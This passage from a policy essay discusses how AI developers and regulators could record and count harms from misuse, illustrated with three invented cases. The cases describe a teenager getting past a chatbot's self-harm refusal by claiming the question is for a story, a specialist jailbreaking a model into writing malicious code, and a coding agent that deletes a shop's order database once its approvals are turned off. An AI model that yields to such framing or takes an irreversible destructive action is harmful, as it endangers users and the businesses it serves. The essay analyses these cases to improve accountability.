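For a safety claim, the developer should use the rate of 6.25, because a claim about stated conditions must be based on harms and exposure under those conditions. Beside it, the developer should publish the rate of 18 and the share of use that the claim covers, here 80%. When the conditions change, the developer should recalculate the previous year's rate under the new ones. The rate would then be about 2.9 in both years, and readers would see that nothing had improved.

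A regulator looking for early warnings needs reports of serious harm from permitted use and foreseeable misuse as they come in, before anyone can calculate a rate of harm per session. Five similar poisonings in a month should prompt a call to the regulator even if nobody yet knows the number of sessions. The regulator should also get a brief note of any serious harm that seemed unforeseeable, because a second one like it would be foreseeable.

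A total count of harms cannot settle liability, because a court has to decide about one injury. The 130 earlier harms may prove that the developer had notice, but a low rate of harm in permitted use proves little about the person who was hurt. Courts need separate findings on what each party contributed, because they cannot apportion fault from a record that contains only the word "misuse". *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a 2026 Colorado law that apportions fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases over certain automated decisions.

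### Three invented cases

A 14-year-old boy, who opened his account without a parent's consent, asks a chatbot how to hurt himself. It refuses, but answers after he says the question is for a story. He is injured but survives.

An engineer at a small online shop gives a coding agent full administrator rights and turns off its approval requests, both against its manual. The engineer asks the agent to free up disk space, and the agent deletes the database of customer orders.

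A security specialist works for three weeks across 40 accounts, combining unpublished tricks until a model helps with malicious code. The specialist uses the code to shut down a clinic's booking system for two days. The developer has hired outside testers, fixed what they found and closed the accounts it detected.

A record with one label would contain three cases of misuse.

| | The boy | The coding agent | The specialist |
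|---|---|---|---|
| Stated conditions | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Foreseeable? | Yes | Yes | No, the first time |
| Safeguard | Failed after one more sentence | Switched off | Failed after three weeks |
| System's contribution | Unclear, possibly large | Most | Little |
| Cheapest prevention | Developer | Shop and developer | Clinic, then developer |

The boy broke at least two rules, but the developer's logs contain many conversations like his, and he got round the refusal with a few words. It is unclear how much the AI contributed to the harm, because he was already in distress and might have found the information elsewhere. A reviewer who read the whole conversation could probably reduce that uncertainty. The developer could have prevented the harm most easily, since the boy's parents did not know about the account and he was in no state to protect himself.

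In the shop's case, the developer warned in the manual that broad permissions and a vague request could lead to deletions, so it evidently foresaw this risk. As with Kiro, the permissions made the deletion possible, but the agent selected it. The shop could have set narrower permissions in a few minutes. The developer could have made the agent stop before any irreversible action, even with approvals turned off, which would also have protected its other customers.

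The specialist's case is the hardest to classify. The developer hired testers because it expected people to try such things, but it had no reason to expect this route to succeed, and few people have the skill or patience to find it. The event still counts as a safeguard failure and stays in the total. The model's contribution was small because the specialist could have written most of the code alone, and the clinic had left a known security hole open for a year.

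If the clinic sued, the developer might argue that the jailbreak broke the chain of causation. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), the developer would have to prove who the user was, that this user jailbroke the model, and possibly that its safeguards were sufficient. Good records would help prove this, which gives careful developers a reason to keep them. If a second person used the same method six months later, the developer could no longer argue that the jailbreak was unforeseeable.

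### Objections to counting misuse

Once people know that a harm happened, they may decide that anybody could have foreseen it. Reviewers can limit this bias by using only evidence dated before the harm, or by judging the use without knowing its outcome. For example, somebody could give them descriptions of ten unusual uses, only one of which led to an injury, and ask which ones a developer should have expected. If they pick all ten, their standard is too loose. Some bias will remain, which is a reason to publish the total as well as the rate that depends on the foreseeability label.

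A more serious worry is that developers will reduce the count by refusing more questions and reading more conversations. A chatbot that refused every question about medicines would add no wrong doses to the count, but a parent who got no answer might guess the dose, and the count would miss any harm that followed. Developers could publish refusal rates for harmless questions alongside the harms, and ask a sample of refused users what they did next, though neither measure would capture all of the missing harm.

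The loss of privacy depends on what developers do with the conversations. To count harms, they need to read the conversation behind each complaint and a random sample to estimate exposure. Predicting which users mean harm would require far more information. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that a model would need extensive personal information to judge a user's intent, and that giving it this access would create new risks of leaks. A regulator that requires the count should therefore limit how much developers may read and how long they may keep it.

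Developers that release their models' weights cannot see most of the ways those models are used. Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, says that guardrails are modestly effective on hosted models but that sophisticated users can turn to open ones. If misuse is counted only on hosted models, they will look worse than models whose misuse goes uncounted. An open-weight developer should therefore report its misuse rate as unknown rather than zero. It can still answer most of the five questions when a case comes to light, and only one of the foreseeability tests requires the developer's own logs. Companies that host open models for others can also keep counts. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, propose that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. That would still leave use on private machines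 largely invisible.

Counting a harm against a product does not excuse the person who used it badly, and the record still includes that person's breach of the rules. For example, *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) treats AI-invented legal citations as a foreseeable engineering risk, and still holds the lawyer who signs the filing responsible for its content. In such a case, the firm that sold the tool and the lawyer who trusted it can both have been careless.

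*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would go much further in protecting developers. To encourage firms to join a system of private oversight, it proposes shielding those that join from tort claims for harm caused by user misuse. Firms would still have their statutory duties, and a weaker version would only presume that they had taken reasonable care. A legislature that adopted the shield would still need to count harms from misuse to tell whether the shielded firms had become careless. It would also have to define misuse independently of each developer's terms, because otherwise a developer would enlarge its own shield whenever it banned another use.

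### Should the defences be somewhere else?

Narayanan and Kapoor also question how much we can learn about a model from its misuse. They argue that safety is mostly not a property of a model, because whether an output does harm depends on context that the model lacks. For example, a fraudster might ask for an email that reminds a colleague of an urgent deadline and includes a link. The email resembles thousands of honest ones, and the danger is in the web page behind the link. To refuse such requests reliably, a model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. Email scanners and lists of dangerous addresses work better, and they also stop scams that humans wrote. The main defences should therefore be where attackers use the output.

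Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is persuasive for much malicious misuse, and the record can reflect it. For the phishing email, a reviewer would note that the model contributed little and that the email provider could have prevented the harm most easily. But the argument is about where to put defences, and it gives little reason to leave the harm uncounted. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want developers to publish transparency reports, and they think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of harmful use, since they profit from beneficial use.

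Their essay also makes an exception for people who rely on flawed models for medical or legal advice, and accepts that studying the model makes sense in those cases. The overdose is one of them, so a developer could not use the essay's argument to explain it away.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place of use, and that blanket statements for either side do not help. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed some exceptions, such as sexual images of children. The spread of agents further supports O'Keefe's view. A fraudster who asks a model only for an email hides the purpose, but telling an agent to find the targets, write to them and log in with their stolen passwords reveals the whole plan, which gives the agent's developer a much better chance of stopping it.

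In 2026 the two returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They still prefer resilience, such as better security for hospitals and power grids, to restrictions on what companies can release, partly because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They concede that restricting access might help in the short run and that the transition will not be smooth by default. If a restriction gives a hospital a few more months to fix its systems, restriction and resilience support each other.

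Downstream defenders also need to know how people misuse AI, but they can learn little about this from public data. Narayanan and Kapoor note a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers use it. Malicious use and misuse account for 3,828 incidents (43%) in Allmendinger and colleagues' data, but the coders could not name a provider or deployer for 1,706 of them. Without knowing which product was used, nobody can look up its rules or test its safeguards. Developers could fill some of these gaps from their own records.

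### Products that do not work

Raji and colleagues are more concerned about products that fail legitimate users than about products that work for people who misuse them. They argue that much of the debate about AI, including the fear of misuse, assumes that products do what their makers claim. From a database of more than 800 cases, they selected 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology caused the reported harm. Their examples include a Michigan system that made more than 20,000 false accusations of unemployment fraud. Because they selected for failures, the 283 cases do not show that failures outnumber misuse.

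They call fitness for the intended use a useful but incomplete test of whether a product works, since some intended uses are impossible. If a company sells software to detect criminality from a face, a police force can follow every instruction and still get worthless results. If the record covered only whether the force met the stated conditions, it would show nothing wrong with the use. Answering the question about the system's contribution would reveal the failure.

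Raji and colleagues also treat some preventable misuse as a product failure. Designers can anticipate bad photographs, and Raji and colleagues consider a system without instructions, warnings or error messages to deal with them to be malfunctioning. Instructions alone may not be enough. Amazon advised users to raise Rekognition's confidence threshold, but Raji and colleagues write that users did not read the manuals containing this advice. A better precedent is a smoke alarm that Nest Labs recalled in 2014. Owners could silence it by waving, but the company found in testing that other movements could switch it off by accident. No sensor can recognise a wave perfectly, so the alarm needed a second protection against accidental silencing.

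The 2022 paper described fears of losing control of AI as extremely premature. That part has aged, because models have since broken into real organisations during tests. But highly capable models still give people wrong doses and voting deadlines, and people more easily trust a wrong answer from a product that is usually right.

The separated record could help settle how much of the harm fits each argument. Suppose 90 of the 130 foreseeable misuse harms in the invented ledger came from people who believed a false answer, and the 50 permitted harms had the same cause. Then 140 of the 200 harms would be product failures that no email scanner could prevent. If only 10 of the 130 came from false answers and the rest from fraud, money for prevention would probably do more good at banks and email providers.
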